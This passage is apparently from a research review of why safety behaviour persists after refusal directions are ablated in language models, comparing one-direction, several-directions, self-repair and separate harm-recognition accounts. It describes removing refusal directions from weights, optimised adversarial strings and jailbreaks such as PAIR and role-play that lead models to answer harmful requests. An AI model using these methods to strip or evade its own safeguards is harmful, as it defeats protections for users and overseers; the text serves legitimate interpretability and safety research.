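All four changes go the way the one-direction view predicts, but Young ran each search only once. Repeated searches on the smaller Qwen models had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. If the larger models vary as much, the difference between two searches would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so even the Gemma 4 result could be partly due to chance.

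Two of the corrected models also became much less capable. Gemma-4-31B scored 21.4 points lower than the original model on average across five benchmarks, and OLMo-2-32B 8.1 points lower. That damage may have caused some of the fall in refusal. After the correction, WildGuard still labelled 29.9% of the four models' replies as refusals, so this leak can't be the whole explanation.

### Evidence that one direction is enough

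These errors don't establish that refusal has only one direction. A more direct test is to remove additional directions and see whether refusal falls further. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They defined the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions needed to control it reliably, by both adding and ablating them. Each direction up to that number should improve control, and any more should make little difference.

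They tried sets of one, two, three and five directions, extracted in three ways, and used Qwen3.8-27B to judge whether replies were refusals and whether they were coherent. One direction was enough to control ordinary safety refusals, and adding more brought little improvement. In the Qwen model, ablating three or five directions began to make the replies incoherent.

The one-direction view predicts this pattern, which is probably the best evidence for the view. But each ablation test used 50 requests, with three replies to each, so the tests could easily miss a mechanism behind a few per cent of refusals.

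The finding also applies only to refusals that come from safety training. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions could not reliably control these refusals, and the direction for safety refusals had little effect on them. A model might therefore keep refusing after a successful ablation because it is following an instruction to refuse.

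Results from Arditi and colleagues on Llama-2 7B, now an old model, fit the possibility that removal was incomplete. After they edited the model's weights to remove the refusal direction, HarmBench's classifier rated 79.9% of its replies to harmful requests as harmful without the default system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), but only 22.6% with it. The prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content did not fully explain the difference.

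Foo and Lee tested a different kind of model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Ablating the fitted direction at layer 16 changed the refusal margin by 7.10, while ablating random directions changed it by no more than 0.02, so the effect depends on which direction is ablated. Adding the fitted direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24.

Random directions are a weak control, however, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they barely overlap with anything the model uses. Foo and Lee also tried directions that separated one set of harmless prompts from another. Ablating these changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The largest change slightly exceeds the 1.79 they measured after switching to naturally worded harmless prompts, so it is hard to say how much of the original 7.10 was specific to harm.

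They also looked at whether ablation changed the replies themselves, and the results varied widely between models:

| Model | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The one-direction view can explain this. Subtracting the change from the starting margin leaves Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral slightly below zero, while Ultravox stays above 5 and DeSTA2.5 above 2. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 would therefore still lean towards refusing, and they are the two models that kept almost all their refusals. Foo and Lee suggest that the higher starting margins may have contributed, but warn that the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so the subtraction is only suggestive. They also ablated only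 one layer at a time, which makes incomplete removal more likely than with the usual method.

### A better direction could be a blend

If refusal has one direction and removal was incomplete, the remaining safety behaviour should approach zero as the estimate of that direction improves. Ablating further directions should then have no additional effect. The requests a model still refuses should be the ones whose activations keep the largest component along the true direction.

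The main objection is that a single direction that removes refusal more completely may do so by combining several. Suppose a model has two refusal directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and typical harmful requests activate both equally, producing (6, 6). The difference in means points halfway between them, at about (0.71, 0.71), and ablating it leaves (0, 0). The experimenter would see refusal disappear and might conclude that refusal had only one direction.

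A request that activates only the first direction produces (8, 0). Ablating the same blend leaves (4, −4), so half of the original refusal signal remains. Ablating a direction closer to (1, 0) would remove more of this signal, but it would no longer fully remove the signal from typical requests.

The difference in means is particularly likely to hide such a structure because, if there are several kinds of refusal, it averages them. Wang and colleagues note that the method is equivalent to clustering the differences between harmful and harmless activations with only one cluster. They also found that distinct directions could control safety refusals about equally well, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering along different directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. These directions might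 all be imperfect estimates of one true direction, or different mixtures of several.

A low average refusal rate can't show whether refusal has one direction, because removing either a good estimate of a single direction or a good blend of several can produce it. A better test would be to find the best direction for each kind of request and try removing it on the other kinds. If refusal has one direction, an accurate estimate from any kind of request should work on all of them. If it has several, improving the direction for one kind should eventually leave more refusal in another. Without such a test, someone could blame any remaining refusal on a poor estimate, and the one-direction view would be impossible to refute.

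## The view that several directions carry refusal

Developers train models to refuse for many different reasons, and the training doesn't require all those refusals to use the same direction. If they use several, ablating one leaves the others in place. On this view, those other directions produce the safety behaviour that remains.

The best evidence for this view is in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues lowered refusal by ablating directions chosen so that removing them would barely change the signal along the standard refusal direction. This suggests that refusal does not depend on that signal alone.

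### A signal left in place

Suppose the later layers of a model compute a refusal signal as the dot product of the activation with w = (0.8, 0.6, 0). A request for a forged medical note produces the activation (5, 2, 1), so the signal is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 2, 1), and the signal falls to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

We assume for this example that the model refuses formally if the signal is at least 3 and gives a warning if it is at least 1. The model refuses before the ablation. Afterwards, it writes the note but still warns that forgery is illegal.

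*Minionese* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a threshold. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra tested three models on harmful requests in 18 languages, altered in four ways. For nearly every combination of language and alteration, a model either mostly refused or mostly complied. A threshold would produce this pattern, but they measured only refusals, so their results don't support the example's lower threshold for warnings.

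This example also fits the one-direction view if the ablated direction was a poor estimate of w, since ablating w itself would bring the signal to zero. The two views differ only if parts of the model read along different directions. Suppose the layers that produce warnings read along (0, 0, 1), and the activation's third coordinate is 1. Ablating w doesn't change that coordinate, so the warning would survive even a perfect removal of the direction for formal refusal.

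### What adding and removing a direction can prove

If adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, that direction can trigger refusal, but others may be able to as well. Adding a large vector can also push activations to values that ordinary requests never produce, so what triggers refusal in this test may not be what usually causes it.

Removing a direction tests how far refusal depends on it, but the result can mislead. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds a threshold of 3, and two directions each contribute 2. The total is 4, so the model refuses. Removing either direction leaves 2, and refusal stops. An experimenter who removed only one of them might conclude that it alone carried refusal.

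If each direction contributes 4 instead, removing either one leaves enough signal for a refusal. Both would look irrelevant when tested separately, even though together they produce every refusal.

Experimenters need to remove directions together as well as separately. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) and *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) both report that removing several directions leaves less refusal than removing one. This fits the several-directions view but doesn't rule out the one-direction view. If the first direction was a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true one, removing a second could eliminate what the first missed. The results also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that removing more than one direction did little to reduce ordinary safety refusals further.

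### Searching for directions by their effects

Wollschläger and colleagues studied seven 2024 chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, instead of averaging activations. They aimed for a direction that made the model refuse harmless requests when added, stopped it from refusing harmful requests when ablated, and otherwise left its replies to harmless requests unchanged.

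Their first result is that ablating a direction optimised to remove refusal gave an average attack success rate of 71.9% on JailbreakBench across the seven models, against 72.1% for the difference in means. The two rates differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in any model. This is a problem for the one-direction view, because if the remaining refusal came mainly from a poor estimate of the direction, the optimised direction should have left less of it.

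This result is limited in two ways. The StrongREJECT judge that produced the figures also penalises vague or incompetent answers, so the missing 28% isn't all refusal. The researchers also generated the target answers by ablating the difference-in-means direction, so the optimised direction was trained to reproduce that direction's effects, perhaps including its failures.

They then looked for regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone starts with a few perpendicular directions and includes every mixture of them with no negative weights. With two directions, this is the quarter of a plane between them. They excluded negative weights because these could make one part of the mixture work against another.

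To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. But as the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked badly, especially in the smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions. The researchers suggest that larger models have room for more directions that control refusal because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest).

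These cones show that many directions can control refusal, but not that the model has many separate refusal mechanisms. Each direction was tested with the others still in place, so if each belonged to a mechanism that could produce refusal by itself, removing one should have had little effect. It seems more likely that refusal needs a combined signal, as in the example with two contributions of 2, or that ablating one direction also weakens the others.

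Some evidence suggests that different directions matter for different requests. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, researchers sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each request. They compared this with using a single direction, generating the same number of randomly varied replies and keeping the best. Using several directions worked better with few attempts, but with many attempts the random variation in replies mattered more.

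### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

Ablating one of two perpendicular directions doesn't directly change an activation's component along the other, but it can change what later layers add to that component. Suppose an activation is (5, 1), and when the first coordinate is above 2, the next layer adds the excess to the second. The layer adds 3, which gives (5, 4). If the experimenter ablates the first coordinate before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer adds nothing, so the second coordinate stays at 1 instead of rising to 4.

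Wollschläger and colleagues found the same kind of effect in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ran the model on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Two perpendicular refusal directions can therefore be parts of the same mechanism.

They proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so that it measures how closely they align regardless of size. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

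cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ), and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

where x is the activation at that layer, and the effects of ablation at earlier layers are included. In other words, ablating either direction must not change how strongly the activations align with the other.

The researchers penalised violations of this condition in their search. They found several directions that approximately met it, each independent of the difference in means and of the directions found before it. Ablating any one of them reduced refusal much more than ablating a random vector did, although the later directions had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect of ablating these directions together grew with each one added and eventually exceeded that of ablating the difference in means.

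This is hard to explain on the one-direction view. If the new directions worked only because they overlapped with the true refusal direction, and the difference in means estimated that direction well, then ablating the new directions should also have weakened the signal along the difference in means.

However, an independent direction could affect a later step, where the model turns its decision to refuse into words, rather than carry a separate decision. Ablating it would stop refusals without changing the original signal. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which may have limited how much the mechanisms they found could differ.

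Another worry is that gradient descent could find directions that affect the output but that no real input activates. To check this, the researchers optimised strings of text that would weaken the first independent direction when the strings were added to harmful prompts. The strings did weaken it, and 36% of the prompts then succeeded, about as many as when the researchers ablated the direction. So text can change the activations along this direction. But the researchers had also optimised the strings to make the model agree to the request, so we can't attribute all of the 36% to the direction.

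### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

A model can use several directions to compute refusal and still depend on one of them at the end. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues found this kind of structure in Llama 3.1 8B by giving the model further safety training and studying how its activations changed.

They trained the model on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless examples, including many jailbreaks. The average StrongREJECT score across the jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear approximation of how training had changed each layer's activations, and split this change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

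The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers. Removing the largest one at layer 25 completely eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse. The smaller directions responded to features of the prompt other than harm. To interpret them, Pan and colleagues traced the activation along each direction back to the words that contributed to it, then measured how much each direction at layer 14 contributed to the dominant one at layer 25:

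| Direction at layer 14 | Main triggers in the prompt | Contribution to the dominant direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | Harmful subjects | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Fifth | Mentions of ChatGPT, common in role-play jailbreaks | 0.094 |
| Sixth | An imagined scene with a demand for a cheerful opening | 0.086 |

Hypothetical framing therefore worked against refusal, while the signs of a role-play jailbreak slightly favoured it. When Pan and colleagues removed the sixth direction, the model stopped refusing jailbreaks from PAIR, an automated method that often uses role-play, but still refused the other kinds.

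Pan and colleagues also compared these directions with a refusal direction fitted in the usual way. Each of the first 100 was nearly perpendicular to the usual direction, yet in many layers the best of them predicted refusal about as well as it did. They suggest that the usual direction combines many smaller features. A direction can do this while overlapping very little with each feature. For example, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to each of 100 mutually perpendicular directions lies entirely in the space they span, because 100 × 0.1² = 1.

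The findings support the claim that several directions influence refusal, but they are weaker evidence about what remains after ablation. The smaller directions seem to work largely by strengthening or weakening the dominant one, and they produced no refusal once it was removed. Young points out that even if refusal is represented in several dimensions, an experimenter may not have to remove several directions to suppress it.

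The method also covers only what the further training added. Llama 3.1 8B could already refuse many harmful requests, and the directions it used for this may not appear in the change. According to an appendix, the supervised training taught the model to label prompts safe or unsafe. The removal tests used this version, so they may reveal more about classifying prompts than about refusing in conversation. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Wollschläger and colleagues counted disclaimers separately, so we can't tell from their results whether disclaimers remain after formal refusals stop, as they do in the worked example.

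The several-directions view also predicts that single-direction ablation should work less well in models that spread refusal over more dimensions. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found evidence of this in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Ablation worked less well when stable rank was higher. Stable rank is 1 if harmful requests all shift the activations along one line, and it rises as the shifts spread more evenly across directions.

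Labunets attributes low stable rank partly to repetitive refusals in the training data. The stable rank of the training targets is 1 if every refusal opens with the same token, and 4 if four openings are equally common. Repetition could explain why removing a single direction suppresses refusal so well in many models. But the evidence comes from one model with about a billion parameters, and varied openings might make refusal harder to remove for other reasons.

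### Whether removing more directions just damages the model

The main objection to experiments that remove several directions is that each removal also deletes anything else the model represents along that direction. With enough damage, a model may stop refusing because it no longer understands the request or can't write a coherent reply. A lower refusal rate would then be weak evidence of how many directions carry refusal.

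Removing five random directions from a residual stream of 1,536 dimensions takes away about 0.3% of an activation's squared length on average, so the number of directions alone isn't much of a problem. But experimenters choose directions because they affect behaviour, and removing those may take away much more.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) gives the objection some support. It tested subtracting the refusal component from vectors that steer other behaviours but can weaken refusal as a side effect. Subtracting one refusal direction best preserved the intended behaviour. Subtracting four or eight removed more of it without a proportional gain in safety, because the extra directions overlapped with that behaviour.

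One way to test the objection is to remove the same number of directions, chosen differently. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several difference-in-means directions from different layers together, and this worked no better than ablating one, so removing more directions doesn't automatically reduce refusal further. The control would be weak, however, if the directions from different layers pointed almost the same way, because removing several would take away little more than removing one.

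Researchers can also check whether the model still works. Wang and colleagues counted an ablation as successful only if the reply was coherent and not a refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Llama 3 8B's TruthfulQA score from 52.8 to 48.7, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.0. On three other benchmarks, neither ablation changed any model's score by more than 2.7 points. But these scores are for removing single directions, and the objection is mostly about removing several.

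Pan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on ordinary instructions and answers. Their safety-trained model scored 6.59. Removing the dominant direction raised this to 7.04, removing the sixth direction at layer 14 raised it to 7.32, and removing most of the smaller directions together raised it to 7.23. Each removal made the model worse at predicting this text, but only to about its level before safety training, when it scored 7.10.

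Removing the sixth direction stopped refusals of PAIR jailbreaks but not of the others. This is probably a better answer to the objection, because general damage should not be so selective. Still, PAIR was among the jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse most slowly, so those refusals may have been the most fragile. The evidence would be stronger if removing a different direction had stopped the other refusals and left those of PAIR intact, but removing the dominant direction stopped them all.

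## The view that the model rebuilds refusal after the removal

When researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts sometimes change in ways that compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair and have found it in many models doing ordinary tasks such as recalling facts. On the compensation view, the refusals that remain after ablation come from self-repair, so they might reveal little about how the unedited model refuses.

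### The first studies of self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a particular athlete played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on a different prompt, and recorded the logit of the model's preferred answer. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

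McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit. The total effect is the amount the logit changes when the experimenter disables the layer and lets the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers might depend on the missing output.

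Two changes accounted for the difference. With attention layer 18 disabled, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the preferred answer's logit. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest for the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Disabling a layer that contributed 1 unit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3.

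Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in smaller components. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. They disabled single heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using ordinary text instead of prompts about facts, and measured

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

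If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The model showed some self-repair after the removal of many heads in the later layers, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. For a single head, it could be close to zero on one token and more than make up for the removal on another, so that the model predicted the second token better without the head.

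### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. They became more cautious when they found that some of the repair was a side effect of normalisation, the step that divides an activation by its overall size. If an activation is (3, 4), its length is 5, and dividing by the length makes the second number 0.8. Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 4), which has length 4, so the second number becomes 1 after division. This is a 25% increase, although no part of the network responded to the change.

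They roughly estimated that this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Setting a head's output to zero could cause more rescaling than replacing it with output from other text, which matters for refusal because directional ablation also sets a component to zero. The effect is probably modest in most cases. If the refusal direction held 10% of an activation's squared length, removing it would enlarge the rest of the activation by about 5%. But that might be enough to restore refusal for a request near the threshold.

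Another kind of repair happens when removing a component also stops a later one from counteracting it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is 0.7, but no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in final MLP layers to small sets of such neurons, and the sets differed from prompt to prompt.

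The more recent *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such opposition is common even when no part of the model is disabled. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to reverse part of the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. The later layer in each pair also made a larger correction when the earlier layer's output was stronger, so weakening a layer should also weaken the correction that follows. Patrawala and colleagues did not study refusal, but refusal experiments often use three of the model families they tested.

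Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative mechanism that would be closer to a true backup. An early layer might write a signal that a task needs doing, and the first head that can do the task would do it and mark it as done. If an experimenter disabled that head, the signal would remain, and a later head could do the task instead. Some heads that copy names behave roughly like this. Others, such as the heads that continue repeated patterns, don't seem to have replacements, so we can't assume that refusal has one.

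It is also unclear why training would produce a backup. McGrath and colleagues point out that these ablations never happen in normal use, so the ability to withstand them seems like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that training might occasionally break parts of the network and so favour robustness, but they did not test this.

### Refusal features that start out inactive

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report the most direct evidence for compensation in refusal. They studied two 2024 models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful requests, they searched for a small set of sparse autoencoder features whose removal changed the reply from refusal to compliance. They started from features that pointed close to the refusal direction and discarded those that made little difference to how the reply began. Removing the remaining features produced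 harmful replies to 70% of the requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

Many of these supposedly critical features were inactive on the requests in question (77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma). An inactive feature's value is already zero, so removing it should have no effect. Yet when Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of requests that received harmful replies fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They concluded that removing the active features switches on some of the inactive ones, which then restore refusal unless the experimenter removes them too.

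They checked this by removing only the active features and recording the inactive ones. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features switched on, about 97% of them at the marker that opens every input, before the user's request begins.

That location is a problem for the idea of a backup that detects harm. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the opening marker's activations can't contain information about the request. A feature that switches on there must be responding to the ablation itself. It could still affect the reply, because later tokens use information from the marker, but it would push towards refusal whatever the request.

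Another experiment fits this interpretation, at least in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues set the inactive features to positive values at the opening marker and gave the model harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of meditation. Gemma's replies described meditation as potentially harmful at lower values, then as illegal at higher values, where the model also refused to answer. Llama did not refuse, although some of its replies degenerated into repetitions of "no". So the features can cause refusal in Gemma, but the evidence that they do so in Llama is weak. Automated descriptions linked about 31% of Llama's features to punctuation and programming syntax, which doesn't suggest a specialised safety mechanism either.

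An "inactive" feature may also still be present, because the autoencoders in this study output zero for any feature whose signal is below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the signal rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the feature appears to switch on, although the signal has grown by less than a quarter. Some of the features might therefore have been contributing to refusal all along, as the several-directions view holds.

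Before running the check on inactive features, Prakash and colleagues discarded requests for which removing those features alone had no effect. But removing a feature that is inactive on every token can't have an effect. Either some of these features were active on tokens that the first check missed, or the written description of the procedure is imprecise.

In the paper's control experiment, removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful replies in Llama and five in Gemma, so the critical features do matter for refusal. But the experiment does not show how many unrelated features would also switch on after an ablation of this size. If many did, the refusal features might be switching on as part of a general disturbance, not because the model is rebuilding refusal.

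### How to tell a rebuilt refusal from one that was already there

In the early studies of self-repair, later layers could write the missing content back into the residual stream. Ablating the refusal direction r̂ at every layer prevents later layers from restoring it, so a model that rebuilds refusal must use some other direction, s.

On the compensation view, s becomes active, or more active, only after the refusal direction is removed, whereas on the several-directions view it was already active in the unedited model.

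Suppose three models refuse whenever their total refusal signal is above 3. In each, r̂ contributes 6 before ablation and 0 afterwards. Self-repair is the change in the total minus the change in r̂'s contribution.

| State of s | s before | s after | Total before | Total after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already active | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Newly active | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Strengthened | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

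Counting refusals can't distinguish these three models, because they all refuse before any ablation and after the ablation of r̂ or s alone, and all comply once both directions are ablated. The experimenter has to measure the activation along s on the same requests, with and without the ablation of r̂. The several-directions view predicts no change in this activation when r̂ is ablated, and the compensation view predicts a rise.

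Rescaling could produce a small rise in s, so the experimenter should hold the normalisation fixed. The ablation might also disturb the network in ways unrelated to refusal. The experimenter could check for this by running the same comparison on harmless requests, and again after removing an unrelated direction of similar size. If s rose just as much in those tests, the rise would not be specific to harmful requests or to the loss of r̂. The measurements should also continue into the reply, because a model that writes out its reasoning might restore refusal there.

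Removing r̂ gradually would also help. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures how a direction's total effect changes with the amount of ablation, and notes that earlier studies mostly looked for compensating parts after a complete deletion. This method could show whether s rises steadily as r̂ weakens or only once the activations leave the range that ordinary requests produce. A steady rise would be better evidence than a late one that compensation is part of how the model normally works.

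### What existing experiments can tell us

No known study directly measures self-repair after a single refusal direction is ablated. Young lists self-repair as one possible reason some newer models keep more refusal after the same edit, but did not measure it. Fine-tuning can teach a model to rebuild refusal when its refusal direction is missing, so self-repair is possible, but this is not evidence that ordinary safety training produces it.

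In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) disabled each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and none of these changes lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests. This might look like compensation. The rate also stayed at 100% when he disabled a whole attention layer, such as layer 12, except for the first, without which the model produced gibberish. Kwon counted refusals by phrase matching and confirmed that the interventions changed the model's outputs. In a check on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, he again found no single component whose removal selectively stopped refusal.

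Redundancy would explain this just as well. If ten heads each add 1 to a refusal signal and the model refuses above 3, removing any one of them leaves 9, and the other nine heads do what they did before. All ten could write along the same direction, so the result is also compatible with the one-direction view. A refusal rate of 100% also doesn't show whether the signal weakened, because it could fall from 10 to 4 and the model would still refuse every request. Kwon did not test individual MLP neurons or sparse autoencoder features, so one of those could still be essential.

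Two experiments on directions give more direct evidence, and both tend to suggest that the remaining refusal was already active before the removal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers, whereas the other should have grown stronger if the model were compensating. However, the search selected directions by their effect on an otherwise unedited model, so it would have missed any direction that became active only after the ablation.

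*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports the other experiment. After a safety refusal direction was removed at every layer, WildGuard still labelled roughly 30% to 50% of replies as refusals on requests that models decline for reasons other than safety, such as requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal in the study suppressed refusal much more broadly. This mixed direction came from the unedited model, so it could only capture differences already present there. If the remaining refusals had come from a route that was dormant in the unedited model, that route should still have been able to switch on after the mixed direction was removed. This is decent evidence against compensation for those requests, though the result might differ for harmful requests that a model still refuses.

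A backup route that responds to harmful requests and ignores harmless ones would also need information about which requests are harmful. After the ablation, none of that information can come from r̂, so the compensation view can be right only if the model still represents harmfulness somewhere else.

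## The view that recognition of harm survives and shapes the wording

Models still represent harmfulness after their refusal direction is removed. On the separate-recognition view, this explains much of the safety behaviour that remains, especially warnings and disclaimers. A model needs information about harm for many tasks besides refusing, such as answering legal questions or summarising a news story about fraud, so training is unlikely to store it only along the refusal direction. After ablation, a model may agree to write a fake doctor's note, but its activations still represent the request as involving lawbreaking, which makes the reply likely to mention the law. On this view, the model was already fairly likely to write such a warning before ablation but even more likely to refuse, so the warning is not a weakened refusal.

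### Two positions in the prompt

A chat program adds a few template tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the message and the start of the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token, where researchers usually look for the refusal direction. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, all now old models.

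Leaving out the template tokens lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 refused from 96% to 59%, as measured by phrase matching. The share fell by about 15 points in Llama 2 and 17 in Qwen2. This suggests that the models form much of the refusal while processing the template tokens, which come after the request.

To see what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues used requests where harm and refusal come apart. Some were harmful requests that the model answered. Others were harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy. They averaged the activations on refused harmful requests to get one centre and on accepted harmless requests to get another, then scored each unusual request:

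s = cos(x, refused harmful centre) − cos(x, accepted harmless centre)

For example, a harmful request that the model answered might have cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 at the last instruction token, so s is 0.3 and the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last template token, the cosines might be 0.4 and 0.7, so s is −0.3 and the request is closer to the accepted harmless ones. The real results followed this pattern, with activations grouping mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at the end of the template.

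Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each position by subtracting one mean activation from another. At the last instruction token, they subtracted the mean for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction. At the last template token, they subtracted the mean for accepted requests from the mean for refused ones to get a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them and the refusal direction up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models.

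### Separating the two directions

Both directions can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A model that started treating a harmless instruction as harmful should switch from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only became more inclined to refuse should still answer "No".

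Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions switched the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mostly carries surface signals of refusal and that changing it leaves the model's judgement of harm intact.

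Adding the harmfulness direction moved the model away from the wording of a refusal, which is good evidence that the direction represents harm. The evidence that the model's judgement of harm survives the loss of refusal is weaker. Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce affirmative answers on harmless instructions, where they were wrong, so the subtraction may just push the model towards agreeing. Agreeing would also give the correct answer on harmful instructions, because all the listed questions pair "Certainly" with harm. Reversing the pairing would show whether the model still judges harm correctly or is only agreeing.

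The two interventions also covered different tokens. The harmfulness direction was applied only to the tokens before the added question. The refusal direction was applied to the whole input, because applying it to the instruction alone had almost no effect.

### Harm signals that outlast refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks also lowered the refusal score but left the harm score high, with the model's activations still close to those for harmful requests. Persuasive rewording, however, sometimes lowered both scores. Fine-tuning on up to 400 examples of compliance made the models accept harmful requests but hardly changed the harm score.

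However, the harm score did not always survive. Zhao and colleagues turned it into a classifier and tested it on harmful requests that the models had answered without any jailbreak. It labelled 94% of them harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. The models may therefore have answered some of these requests because they did not recognise the harm, though the classifier could also have missed a signal.

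None of these experiments used directional ablation. The most direct evidence on ablated models comes from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), which compared base, chat and edited versions of four small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The edits removed the refusal direction from the weights. For each version, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction that separated 100 harmful prompts from 100 harmless ones, then tested it on new prompts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

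The average AUROC was 0.98, and each edited model scored within 0.003 of its chat version. The directions also separated harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they were not just detecting alarming words.

The geometry helps to explain how the signal survives. In the four chat models, the harm direction that Llorente-Saguer fitted across the prompt's tokens was about 73 degrees from the direction at the last template token, which the standard recipe for refusal uses. At that angle, ablating one direction would remove less than a tenth of the other's squared length.

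At the last template token, however, projecting out the direction lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40. Information about harm therefore seems to survive mostly on the earlier tokens, and a warning in the reply would have to depend on the information there. The calculation used recorded activations from one layer, so it doesn't show what happens when a model runs with the direction ablated.

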